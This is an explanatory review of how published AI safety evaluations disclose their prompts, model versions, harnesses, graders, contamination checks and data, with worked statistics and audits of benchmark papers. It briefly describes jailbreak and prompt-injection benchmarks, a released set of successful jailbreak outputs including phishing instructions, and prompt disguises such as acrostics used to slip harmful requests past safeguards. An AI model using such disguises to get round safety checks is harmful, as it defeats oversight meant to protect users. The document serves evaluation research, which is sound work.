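# Transparency and accountability in published AI safety evaluations

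## What must a safety evaluation disclose for an outsider to check it?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does, or could do, something harmful, such as helping a user build a weapon or break into a computer. Many are benchmarks, which researchers use to compare systems on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers run them before they release a model, and lawmakers have started to rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

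Most people who depend on the results of a safety evaluation see only a document about it, usually one of three kinds. Researchers who build a new benchmark describe it in a benchmark paper and report how some existing models scored. A developer publishes a system card (sometimes called a model card) with each new model, reporting the results of its own tests. A third-party report comes from an organisation that tested somebody else's model. METR and Apollo Research, which specialise in such tests, have published third-party reports, as has the UK government's AI Security Institute.

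A single system card can include both first-party evaluations, which the developer runs on its own system, and third-party evaluations, which someone else runs. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company states that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, but the card also covers work by outside testers, including METR. Readers therefore have to check who produced each result, because they can't always infer this from the type of document.

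### One result, from test to publication

Suppose a system card included the sentence "the model gave harmful answers to 10% of 500 prompts." An outsider could do almost nothing with this finding, even though it looks complete.

An outsider needs to see the evaluation's prompts or, where publishing them would be dangerous, a sample and an account of who wrote the prompts and how the testers chose them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reread 160 prompts that an earlier team had written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. One of these supposedly harmful prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. A model that answers harmless prompts like these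 gets a bad safety score for behaving properly. It is just as easy to write prompts so crude that any model would refuse them, which makes every model look safe.

An evaluation must also disclose exactly which model it tested. According to *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a catalogue of pitfalls in security research on language models, a single model name can cover several internal versions, so testers should give the exact snapshot or the date of access. Anthropic's card describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having identical weights (the numbers that training produces) and differing only in their safeguards. A "helpful-only" version with no safeguards also exists during training. On the company's website, safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation, improved how the model handled harmful requests. The invented 10% could have come from any of these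 set-ups. Even an exact version number may not be enough. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model under one fixed version behaved differently in August than in June, and had begun to refuse two veterinary questions.

An evaluation must also disclose its harness, the software around the model during a test (prompts, tools, stopping rules and environment). In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same test items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. With the open-ended form, models scored 4.8 percentage points safer on a test of social bias and 19.6 points safer on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. He graded the two formats by different methods, so the gap reflects the whole measuring procedure and is not evidence of a change in the models. A 19.6-point shift could still wipe out the invented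 10%, or nearly triple it.

Part of the harness question is elicitation, the effort that testers spend on drawing out what a model can do. The number of attempts alone can produce almost any failure rate. Suppose that each attempt at any of the 500 prompts has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer. If testers count a prompt as failed when any answer to it is harmful, they will report about 1% with one attempt per prompt, just under 10% with ten, and 98% with 392. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 attempts at each prompt and its rival was scored on a single output. The result of a single attempt also depends partly on luck, because the same model may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testers who ask only once misclassify 7.6% of prompts.

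Somebody, or something, then decided that fifty of the answers were harmful. The grader may be a person, a simple program or an LLM judge, meaning a language model that does the grading. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what the grader's mistakes do to the published figure, in the simple case where its error rates are the same for every prompt:

reported rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

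To interpret a reported rate of harmful answers, a reader needs the grader's definition of "harmful", its error rates on this particular model's answers, and its version. A grader that catches every harmful answer but also flags one harmless answer in ten will report 10% for a model that never gave a harmful answer. A grader that raises no false alarms but misses half of the harmful answers will report 10% when the true rate is 20%. The version matters because *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a newer release of the same LLM judge can return verdicts that differ by more than ordinary rerun noise.

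Contamination is the system's access to test items or their answers, in training or during the test, and it distorts the score. In the invented case, it would probably make the model look safer than it is. If the 500 prompts had been public for a year and the developer had trained the model to refuse them, it might still answer 500 new ones. A reader needs to know whether the testers checked for contamination, and how. Outside testers sometimes cannot know whether it occurred, because they have no access to a closed model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) therefore proposes a reporting form that accepts "unknown" as an entry. An explicit "unknown", preferably with a reason, shows the reader that someone considered the question, while a blank leaves the reader unable to tell whether anyone did.

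An evaluation should also disclose conflicts of interest, which are financial or personal ties that could bias the evaluator. The tie is obvious in a first-party evaluation, where a company tests its own product, but readers of a third-party report may not know about a tie unless the testers describe it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for third-party reports that covers how the testers were chosen, who paid them, and what access, time and computing power they had. Other kinds of ties should be disclosed too. Gringras discloses that he built his test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested, and reports a version of the analysis that excludes it.

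### Disclosed, valid, true

Even if the invented card answers all of these questions, the 10% figure could still be worthless, because three different things are involved and they are easy to confuse.

Disclosure is about what the document contains, and validity is about whether the test measures what its makers say it does. Truth is about whether the claim itself is correct, in this example whether the model gives harmful answers to about one in ten requests of this kind.

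The dating-app prompts show that disclosure does not make a test valid. Chouldechova and colleagues could show that some of the prompts measured nothing harmful because the earlier team had published them. A valid test can also give an inaccurate result. Even if a test is flawless, 50 failures in 500 are compatible, through sampling error alone, with a true rate anywhere between roughly 7% and 13%. A developer may also run a careful test, get the right answer and publish only one line about it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), an audit of papers that use LLM judges, states that a missing disclosure and a wrong conclusion "are different complaints".

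Disclosures can also be false. Angulo and colleagues concede that outsiders cannot verify what a tester enters in their form, and they worry that the form gives people more places to claim a control without evidence. A gap in a document means that an outsider cannot check the result on that point, but it is not evidence that the result is wrong unless there is a further argument about why the gap is there.

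### How a disclosure audit works

In a disclosure audit, readers score documents against a list of items that should be reported. The main result is a disclosure rate, the share of the audited documents that report a given item. The main difficulty is making the scores mean the same thing for every document and every reader. The audit by Angulo and colleagues is a good one to follow because they wrote down nearly every step, including those they failed to carry out as planned.

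The audit's sampling frame, the list of documents it drew from, contained 41 documents: twelve system cards, twenty benchmark papers and nine third-party reports. It included every system card and third-party report that met its criteria within a set period, and twenty benchmark papers chosen at random from 135 that had passed a filter on titles. These choices determine which documents a disclosure rate describes. Seven organisations wrote 21 of the 41 documents, and documents from one organisation tend to share a template, so the sample holds fewer than 41 independent cases.

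A system card may report fifty evaluations and a third-party report only one. To make the documents comparable, the coders scored one evaluation in each, always the first in the body text to report a capability score, even if a better-documented one came later. This rule stops coders from searching each document for its best-documented evaluation. Because the audit looked at capability scores, any conclusion drawn from it about safety evaluations is an inference.

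Angulo and colleagues froze their codebook, the written rules for scoring, before the main round of coding. For each item, a coder searched the document for set terms and entered 2 if the document stated the information in full, 1 if it mentioned the matter without the required detail, 0 if the search found nothing, and "not applicable" if the item could not apply. Every score above zero needed a page reference. In the manual's worked example, a system card reports "single attempt" and an unnamed "standard internal evaluation stack". It scores 1 for elicitation because it names no harness that a reader could look up. The card also states that the testers had disabled network access, so it scores 2 for contamination during the test.

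These scores measure only the quality of the reporting. Staufer and colleagues, who scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a similar scale, point out that a report gets full marks for reporting on review if its writers state that nobody reviewed the work and justify this.

Finally, two people code the same documents without consulting each other. If they often disagree, the disclosure rate depends on who coded the documents. Angulo and colleagues used two coders who had not helped design the codebook or the study, and gave them the documents in different orders. They calculated agreement before one of the authors settled the disputed scores. Otherwise, an author who knew the hypotheses could have influenced the agreement figure as well as the scores.

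### Measuring agreement when disclosures are rare

Suppose two coders check the same 100 documents for one item, such as a statement of who funded the test. Each finds it in five documents, but only two documents are on both lists.

| | Coder B: disclosed | Coder B: not disclosed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: disclosed | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Coder A: not disclosed | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

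The two coders gave the same answer for 94 of the 100 documents, marking 2 "disclosed" and 92 "not disclosed". This raw agreement of 94% is only slightly higher than the 90.5% expected if each coder had marked five documents "disclosed" at random. In that case, the chance that both mark a document "disclosed" is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance that both mark it "not disclosed" is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, which add up to 0.905.

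Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, is the share of the remaining room that the coders actually filled:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

Kappa is low because the agreement expected by chance is already 90.5%, and the six disagreements account for most of the remaining 9.5 points. If each coder had found the item in 50 documents, and 47 of those were the same, there would still be six disagreements and raw agreement would still be 94%. But chance agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.88.

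Real ratings can have high observed agreement and a kappa near zero. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all the trials had randomised individuals. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04, which on its face means that the evaluators agreed hardly more than they would have by chance.

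Auditors who expect rare disclosures therefore report a companion measure, often Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no item, chance agreement is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of documents that the coders marked "disclosed". This never exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks as the item gets rarer. In the example, chance agreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.93. For the clinical trials, AC1 was 0.88. If the codes are absent, partial and full, auditors can use weighted versions (weighted kappa, and AC2 in place of AC1), which treat a disagreement between partial and full as smaller than one between absent and full.

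Verbal labels for these numbers need care. The widely used Landis and Koch scale calls a kappa of 0.37 "fair", but *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted the cut-offs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the labels do not carry over to AC1.

Zec and colleagues conclude that it might always be appropriate to use AC1. That seems too generous for disclosure audits. The 0.93 in the example comes almost entirely from the 92 documents in which both coders found nothing. At least one coder found a disclosure in the other eight, but they agreed on only two. In their own audit, Angulo and colleagues likewise call an item's coding untested rather than reliable when nearly all of its scores are zero, because the coders have shown only that they agree when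 a disclosure is absent. Both coders in the example would report a disclosure rate of 5%, but the rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8% once someone settles their disputes.

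## Do benchmark papers release their data and code?

Most papers that introduce a safety benchmark release at least part of it. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the code behind 31 such papers and found a public repository (an online folder of code and data) for 27 (87%). When they tried to run the code, only 12 of the 31 benchmarks worked as released.

An earlier assessment, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), found the same problem. It scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria, including whether outsiders can get the evaluation code and test data, and whether the developers supply a script that replicates their first published results. Each criterion was worth 15 points if fully met, 10 if partly met, 5 if mentioned but not met, and 0 otherwise. Most of the 24 did not let other people replicate their results easily. The sample favoured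 widely used benchmarks and was not limited to safety, so applying that finding to safety benchmarks is an inference. Researchers have since measured whether the released code runs and whether the released tasks are any good.

### Running the code of 31 safety benchmarks

Chu and colleagues covered benchmark papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads, which divert it from its user's task) and hallucination (plausible but false output). They included every one they could find from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 to 1 November 2024. Their figures therefore leave out nearly two years of newer benchmarks, as well as tests of other dangers, such as help with building weapons.

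Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently tested each repository. They followed its instructions on a server with four high-end graphics processors and tried to run its example scripts. If the code still failed after four hours of setup and repair, they marked it as not runnable. When their results differed, the study used the better one. The work took more than 220 hours.

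The paper's percentages are shares of all 31 papers, including four with no repository and three whose repositories contain no code, although the paper often describes them as shares "of repositories". The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Benchmarks | Share of all 31 papers | Share of the 24 with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible repository | 27 | 87% | – |
| Repository contains code | 24 | 77% | 100% |
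| Code runs, with or without repairs | 21 | 68% | 88% |
| Code runs unmodified | 12 | 39% | 50% |
| Flawless installation guide | 5 | 16% | 21% |
| Ethical considerations in the repository | 2 | 6% | 8% |

The choice of denominator matters most for Chu and colleagues' claim, later in the paper, that 61% of benchmark repositories need modification before they run. The 61% represents 19 papers, of which seven have no code and three have code that never ran. The testers got the other nine benchmarks working by changing something.

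Even the 12 benchmarks that ran unmodified passed only a fairly easy test. The testers had experience with language models, the study kept the better of two attempts, and the testers ran only example scripts, without trying to reproduce the scores in the papers. But the results may understate how many benchmarks worked when they were released, because software ages. The most common faults were mismatched versions of software libraries and file paths that existed only on the original author's computer. The file paths were wrong from the start, but a script with no stated library versions may have worked in 2023. Four of the installation guides worked but omitted version numbers, 14 had other problems, and one repository with code had no useful guide.

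The two testers agreed fairly well on whether code ran (kappa 0.70, AC1 0.89). Their agreement on installation guides is harder to interpret, because both rated 22 of the 24 guides "yes" but the published breakdown puts only nine in its two "yes" categories. Those ratings probably recorded whether a usable guide existed, in which case nobody has tested the reliability of the "flawless" count.

The paper also concludes that the deficiencies persisted. Its statistical tests found no significant trend in how often code ran, but they compared half-year groups of two, nine, 16 and three papers. Groups this small could hide a large improvement or decline.

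Benchmark papers are still more likely to have an accessible repository than other papers on the same three topics. Of the 382 non-benchmark papers that Chu and colleagues collected for comparison, only 44% had one. All the papers in both groups appear in four curated reading lists on language-model safety, so the comparison describes the more visible part of the field.

Repairs to benchmark code make results harder to compare. Of the 27 repositories, 21 use OpenAI's Python library, which sends requests to the company's models. Version 1.0.0 of that library replaced its old commands with new ones. Four repositories use the old commands without specifying the required version, and two mix old and new commands, so no single version works. One tester fixed such code by rewriting the commands according to OpenAI's migration guide. The other wrote code to translate between versions, or altered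 the library itself. Both got the benchmarks to run, but with slightly different harnesses. Two research teams could easily do the same and publish scores under one benchmark's name without mentioning the repairs. Chu and colleagues cite user reports that different versions of the library can produce different responses to the same prompt, but their case study compares the repairs and gives no scores, so it doesn't show whether the scores would differ.

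### Citations, working code and famous authors

If researchers avoided benchmarks with broken code, the problem might correct itself. Chu and colleagues looked for signs of such avoidance in citation density, the average number of citations a paper receives per day after its release. Citations only roughly measure use, because people also cite benchmarks they never run.

Papers with runnable code had a higher citation density than papers with no accessible code (p = 0.004), and so did papers whose code ran unmodified (p = 0.005). Papers whose code needed repairs showed no significant advantage. The evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest, because the comparison group contains at most seven papers and the study found no significant difference between code that ran and code that failed, though there were only three examples of failed code.

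The prominence of a paper's authors had a stronger association with citations. The h-index measures a researcher's citation record, and the highest h-index among a paper's authors had a rank correlation of 0.71 with citation density but no significant correlation with code quality. Citations also did not track scores from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style. Prominent authors may attract attention regardless of merit, or they may build more useful benchmarks, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

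In a survey that accompanied the study, 36 of 42 researchers said they expect at least code that runs after some debugging. But 32 of them would spend less than two hours finding out whether a repository is usable. The benchmarks that did run took the testers about two hours on average, including the script's running time, so many potential users would presumably have given up on some of them.

### Checking the tasks themselves

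Once a benchmark's files are public, outsiders can look for faults that its makers missed. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) automated this work in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* with a tool called Auto Benchmark Audit, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7. One AI agent downloads the benchmark's repository and data and lists where to find each task's instructions, reference answer and grading code. A second agent then opens those files one task at a time and looks for mismatches between the instructions and the grading.

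The agent rates each possible fault by imagining five experienced developers who see only the instructions. If most of them could produce a passing answer, there is no fault, however hard the task is. A fault is minor if a competent person could work out what is missing with some investigation. It is major if no amount of expertise would help, or if the tests check for something different from what the instructions describe.

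One major fault was in a task from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. The task was to install Windows 3.11 in an emulator and set it up to accept keyboard input from a program. The grading script checks for the emulator's control channel at one file path that the instructions don't mention, so an AI agent that did everything it was asked but picked another path would fail. This fault can't be found from the instructions or the scores alone.

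Wang and colleagues audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The benchmarks came from the release reports of five recent models and from the papers accepted for the 2025 datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. For big benchmarks, they audited only a subset, often 200 tasks. Their tool found major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

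Most of those benchmarks measure capabilities. The 22 that the study classes under safety and alignment did worse, with major faults in 42.2% of 3,900 tasks, though a few very bad results raise that figure. The tool flagged 197 of the 200 tasks it checked in BenchmarkCards, but only six of 200 in SAGE-Eval. The median across the 22 benchmarks is about 27%. About half of the faults in the safety group concerned grading, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the group's reliance on LLM judges and complicated scoring rules.

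These figures depend on the tool's accuracy, which the study checked in several ways. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed fixes for 21 distinct faults, and the tool found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. It also flagged both tasks that OpenAI had cited as examples of unreliable grading when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. To estimate precision, the share of reported faults that are real, the study's reviewers examined 56 major findings by hand. They fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partial matches.

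If the stricter rate held everywhere, the 25.7% would fall to roughly 19%. This correction is rough because one task can have several findings and the tool also misses faults. A bigger problem is that the 56 findings came from 12 benchmarks of coding, mathematics, computer use and similar skills, none of them a safety benchmark. Deciding whether a test of harmful behaviour has a fair grading rule takes more judgment than spotting a missing file path, so the tool's precision could well be lower on safety benchmarks. The 42% is best read as the share of tasks that somebody needs to check.

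Such checking is at least affordable. An audit cost about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

### Releasing each response as well as each prompt

The tool audited benchmarks in two modes. In the first, it read only the task files. In the second, it also read the grading script's output and recordings of AI agents attempting the tasks. On the benchmarks where Wang and colleagues used both modes, reading the files alone caught on average only 53% of the major faults that the tool found with the recordings.

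To work out how much the faults mattered, they also needed a public record of which system passed which task, so they could do the calculation for only five benchmarks. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some systems changed places in the rankings. A rise alone does not prove that the tasks were faulty, since removing the hardest tasks would also raise scores.

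The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every evaluation should by default include a public record of each test item's content, the test conditions, the model's response and the score for that response.

In the invented system card from the previous section, a model gave harmful answers to 10% of 500 prompts. If the developer released only the prompts, a reader might find that 60 of them ask for nothing harmful, but could not correct the 10% figure. If 35 of the 50 supposed failures were answers to those 60 prompts, the corrected rate would be 15 out of 440, or 3.4%. If only two were, it would be 48 out of 440, or 10.9%. With the responses and verdicts as well, the reader could calculate the corrected rate and regrade the answers to see how often the grader made mistakes.

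Results from many models allow a further check, which test designers in education have long used. For each item, they calculate its discrimination:

discrimination of item *i* = correlation, across models, between the score on item *i* and the total score on all other items

Models that do well on the rest of the test tend to do well on a sound item too, so the correlation is positive. A correlation near zero or below suggests that the item has a wrong answer key, is ambiguous or measures something else. The position paper applies this check to 66 models and 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One question had a discrimination of 0.84. On others, some of the strongest models did worse than weaker ones.

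Another of its examples is a set of simple logic puzzles in which a model must deduce which animal a character fears. The puzzles should all test the same skill, but they fell into groups by whether the right answer was a sheep, a wolf, or a mouse or cat, which suggests that some models were favouring particular animals instead of reasoning.

Both examples are capability tests, but the method should also work for safety tests. If the models that are safest on every other prompt all "fail" one prompt, that prompt may well be harmless, like the request for dating-app tips that Chouldechova and colleagues found. The calculation needs results from many models, though, and a single benchmark paper may test only a handful, so the position paper also asks for a common format that would let researchers pool results. As a demonstration, its authors built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million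 responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. They add that evaluators already have the responses after a test, so the extra work is converting, checking and uploading them.

### Reasons for withholding test data

Safety evaluators have a reason to withhold their data, because it can be dangerous. Chu and colleagues found that the files of JailbreakBench, a widely cited jailbreak benchmark, include 1,803 responses from four language models in plain text that anyone can download. The benchmark's own labels mark 940 of these as successful jailbreaks, and they include phishing instructions and defamatory articles. The repositories contain no warning, although the accompanying paper discusses the ethics. Chu and colleagues say most of the benchmark papers also discuss ethics, so the 6% in the table, which counts warnings in repositories, does not measure how many authors considered the risk.

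They describe repositories like this one as unguarded resources for attackers, but an outsider needs the 1,803 responses to check whether 940 of the attacks really succeeded. In the checklist at the end of their paper, they ask for prominent warnings and guidelines for responsible use. These would still let outsiders check the results but would hardly deter anyone who wanted the material. That risk may be acceptable for a phishing email written by an older model, but not for a correct answer to a question about making a pathogen more dangerous. In that case, there are strong reasons to keep both the question and the answer private.

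The second reason to withhold test items is contamination, since developers collect training data from the web and may pick up published items. Keeping a test set private reduces this risk, though items can still leak. It also means everyone else has to trust whoever holds the items, which is sometimes a company with a commercial interest in them.

The third reason is legal, since a test may contain copyrighted text or data under a licence that forbids redistribution. Chu and colleagues mention that some authors release only part of a dataset for ethical or copyright reasons. They counted data as available if the main scripts ran with the released portion, so their 87% figure for data availability may include partial releases.

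None of these reasons requires an evaluator to withhold everything. One compromise is to publish the procedure and a few samples that are safe to release, and keep the other items private. Readers can then learn who wrote the prompts, what instructions the writers had, how reviewers rejected bad prompts and what rule the grader applied. Another team could write its own items by the same method and see whether it gets similar results. But readers still cannot find individual bad items, because the procedure may look sound even when some prompts meant to be harmful are harmless.

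Controlled access deals with that weakness. The evaluator shows the full set to people who have proved their identity and accepted conditions, and those people can publish what they find. The position paper on item-level data accepts this arrangement, along with holding back part of the test or releasing everything after a fixed delay. It also argues that secrecy makes contamination harder to prevent, because developers can filter test items out of their training data only if they know what the items are. Publishing the items would not stop a developer from training on them deliberately, although public items and responses would make such a developer easier to catch. For public data, Reuel and colleagues recommend encrypting the items or adding a unique identifier that lets developers recognise the files. A delayed release works better against contamination than for dangerous content, since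 a recipe for a weapon is still dangerous a year later.

When evaluators remove material, they can note the omission, say what kind of material it was and explain why they removed it. This takes almost no effort, reveals nothing dangerous and lets readers know that the material was withheld deliberately rather than left out by mistake.

### C-SafeQA: public records, private policy

The careful partial release of C-SafeQA, a Chinese safety benchmark, is useful in some ways and limited in others. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese companies SparkShield and iFLYTEK, describe the benchmark in *Who Judges the Judges?*. They divided an internal safety policy into 269 specific risks and wrote one question and one statement for each, which gave 538 base prompts. They then disguised these with 21 methods, such as hiding the request in an acrostic, to produce 8,877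 more. Four language models answered all 9,415 prompts, producing 37,660 records. A group of models labelled each response safe, unsafe or disputed, and three human experts audited samples without first seeing the labels.

The reference labels provide a rate of unsafe responses for each of the four models, ranging from 11% to 28%, and serve as an answer key for testing seven automated safety judges.

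Yang and colleagues publicly released all 37,660 records, each with the prompt, the response, the name of the model, the reference label and the verdicts of all seven judges. For the disguised prompts, they also give the risk category and the method of disguise. A separate code release has the scripts, prompts and settings for running the seven judges, and a program that checks the files for changes. They also list what they withheld: the internal policy, the links between prompts and specific risks, the tools for disguising prompts, the code that collected the models' responses, and the prompts and software that produced the reference labels.

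With these files, outsiders can recalculate each model's unsafe rate and see which disguises worked best. They can rerun the seven judges and count how often each judge's verdicts differ from the reference labels. They can also read any response and decide whether it is harmful.

But outsiders cannot check whether a label is correct, because "unsafe" means that a response violates the internal policy, which is private. They also cannot rerun the labelling with a different group of models to see whether the labels would change. Every unsafe rate and every judge's error rate depends on the reference labels, so outsiders can confirm the arithmetic but must take the labels on trust. The release also omits the identifiers that connect a disguised prompt to its original, so readers cannot directly look up how a model handled the same request with and without the disguise.

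Someone who wants to test a fifth model faces even tighter limits. They can easily collect its answers because the prompts are public, but the reference labels cover only the first four models' responses, and the means of producing more labels are private. They would have to label the new answers with one of the seven judges, none of which was best on every measure, or use a new labelling process. Either way, the fifth model's unsafe rate would not be strictly comparable with those of the other four.

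Yang and colleagues are open about most of this. They claim that others can reproduce the evaluation from the published records, and they say explicitly that this claim does not cover reconstructing the policy or the labels. The tools for disguising prompts are attack tools, which is a good reason to keep them private. Danger is a less convincing reason for withholding the policy and the labelling prompts when thousands of harmful responses are already online, though a company may have other grounds for keeping an internal policy confidential. An auditor who checked only whether the data and code were available would mark C-SafeQA "yes" on both counts and miss that the standard behind every label is private.

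## Do papers say how the test was run and how answers were graded?

Benchmark papers usually describe how the test was run, but seldom in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two scores about ten points apart for the same model on the same coding benchmark, reported by teams that had used different harnesses. After an afternoon of reading, they still could not tell which score to cite.

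They then audited twelve well-known benchmark papers and their public repositories. Eight of the benchmarks test AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to finish a task. The other four are older "classical" benchmarks, in which a model answers a question or writes a short program in one go. All twelve measure capabilities, so applying the audit's findings to safety evaluations is an inference.

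### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

The audit covered five fields and gave each a score of 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure or 0 for none. A paper's overall score is the plain average of its scores on the fields that apply to it.

| Field | What a reader needs to know | Mean, eight agent papers | Mean, four classical papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, tasks used, version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
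| Harness | Agent software, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, computing environment | 0.44 | – |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Amount of text processed, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Number of failures of each kind, by task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers specified the exact computing environment. An agent usually works inside a container image, a packaged copy of an operating system and its software. Several papers identify the image by a tag, a label that the maintainers can later move to a different image. A digest is an identifier calculated from the image's contents, so it changes whenever the image does. Without a digest, someone who follows the instructions a year later may be testing in a different environment and have no way to notice.

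None of the agent papers reported what the test cost to run, either. Cost roughly indicates how much elicitation the testers did, and it gives teams a motive to run only some of the tasks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that running a full agent benchmark costs thousands of dollars per model, and they describe papers that report results from a subset of tasks without disclosing that the rest were left out.

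The paper for SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix reported problems in real software, scored only 0.20. It got half marks for identity because it gives the number of tasks (2,294) and the rule for passing, but no version number for the data or the grader. It also got half marks for inference settings because it states that the models always output the most likely next word and produced one fix per task, but omits the date and the software that ran the open model. It scored zero for the other three fields. It includes a prompt template but doesn't list the tools, stopping rule or environment. It gives the computing time for training the paper's own model but not for the test, and it discusses examples of failures without counting them.

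Some of these scores could easily have been different, because one person scored each paper once. AgentBench, the highest-scoring agent paper at 0.70, got full marks for inference settings, although it disclosed much the same facts as SWE-bench and also left out the date and the software. MBPP, a classical benchmark, got full marks for cost because it reports the computing used in training, but SWE-bench got no credit for reporting the same thing. Without MBPP's credit for cost, the classical mean would fall from 0.66 to 0.59. For two agent benchmarks, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the web version of the paper failed to load, so the auditor scored only the abstract and the repository. Any zeros these two received may be for information that appears in the rest of the paper.

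In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's table, leaving out the harness field, which applies only to agent papers, lowers the agent mean slightly, to 0.36. This contradicts their suggestion that the field lowers the agent average. The agent papers scored lower than the classical papers on identity, cost and failures, and slightly higher on inference settings.

The finding about digests is the most reliable, since a paper either prints one or doesn't. Safety evaluations of agents run in the same kind of environment, so papers reporting them may well omit digests too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers. They think the remedy is software that automatically records the settings at the end of each run, and they wrote it for two existing agent harnesses in about 30 lines of code each.

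### Missing dates, versions and settings

A much larger audit, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, first posted May 2026, revised September 2026), found even lower disclosure rates. It covered 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that test language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. A language model read and labelled the papers. The rates below come from the roughly one quarter of papers with usable full text.

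| Detail | Share of papers that state it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) |

The 21.2% covers only papers on models with a reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers. The share of papers that disclosed everything rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

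Many papers do not identify the model. The study classed the main model in 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026 as GPT-3.5 or older. Only 207 of those papers name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others say only "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many different models. The study assigned those papers a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023.

The study's main finding is that researchers test outdated models, but the size of the gap it reports depends on the auditors' guesses like this about what papers left out. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available, on an index where GPT-5 scores 150. Among the 746 papers that stated their date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The guesses may not explain the whole difference, because careful authors may also choose newer models.

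Papers in leading medical journals report more. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 such papers, in which 96.9% gave the model version, 50.9% the date and 49.1% the exact prompt. Only 6.3% said whether the model could search the web.

None of these are safety papers, but the data give little reason to think that AI specialists report their tests better than doctors or teachers do. In *Frontier Lag*, 28% of the medical papers stated the evaluation date, compared with 5% of the coding papers. Angulo and colleagues audited AI evaluations and found that only 13% fully reported elicitation.

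### What a pass rate leaves out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on a binary proportion, such as the share of answers graded as harmful.

Even a clearly disclosed binary metric doesn't show how severe the harmful answers were, though a simple rule is easier to apply consistently. In the invented system card from earlier, a model gave harmful answers to 50 of 500 prompts. The rate would be 10% whether those answers were rude jokes or working recipes for a nerve agent.

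Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those 36 give a principled reason for their levels, such as an industry standard or a company's usage policy. The other 22 rely on the authors' judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. So when a benchmark reports an average severity of 2.5 on a five-point scale, readers usually can't tell whether the step from 2 to 3 is as serious as the step from 4 to 5.

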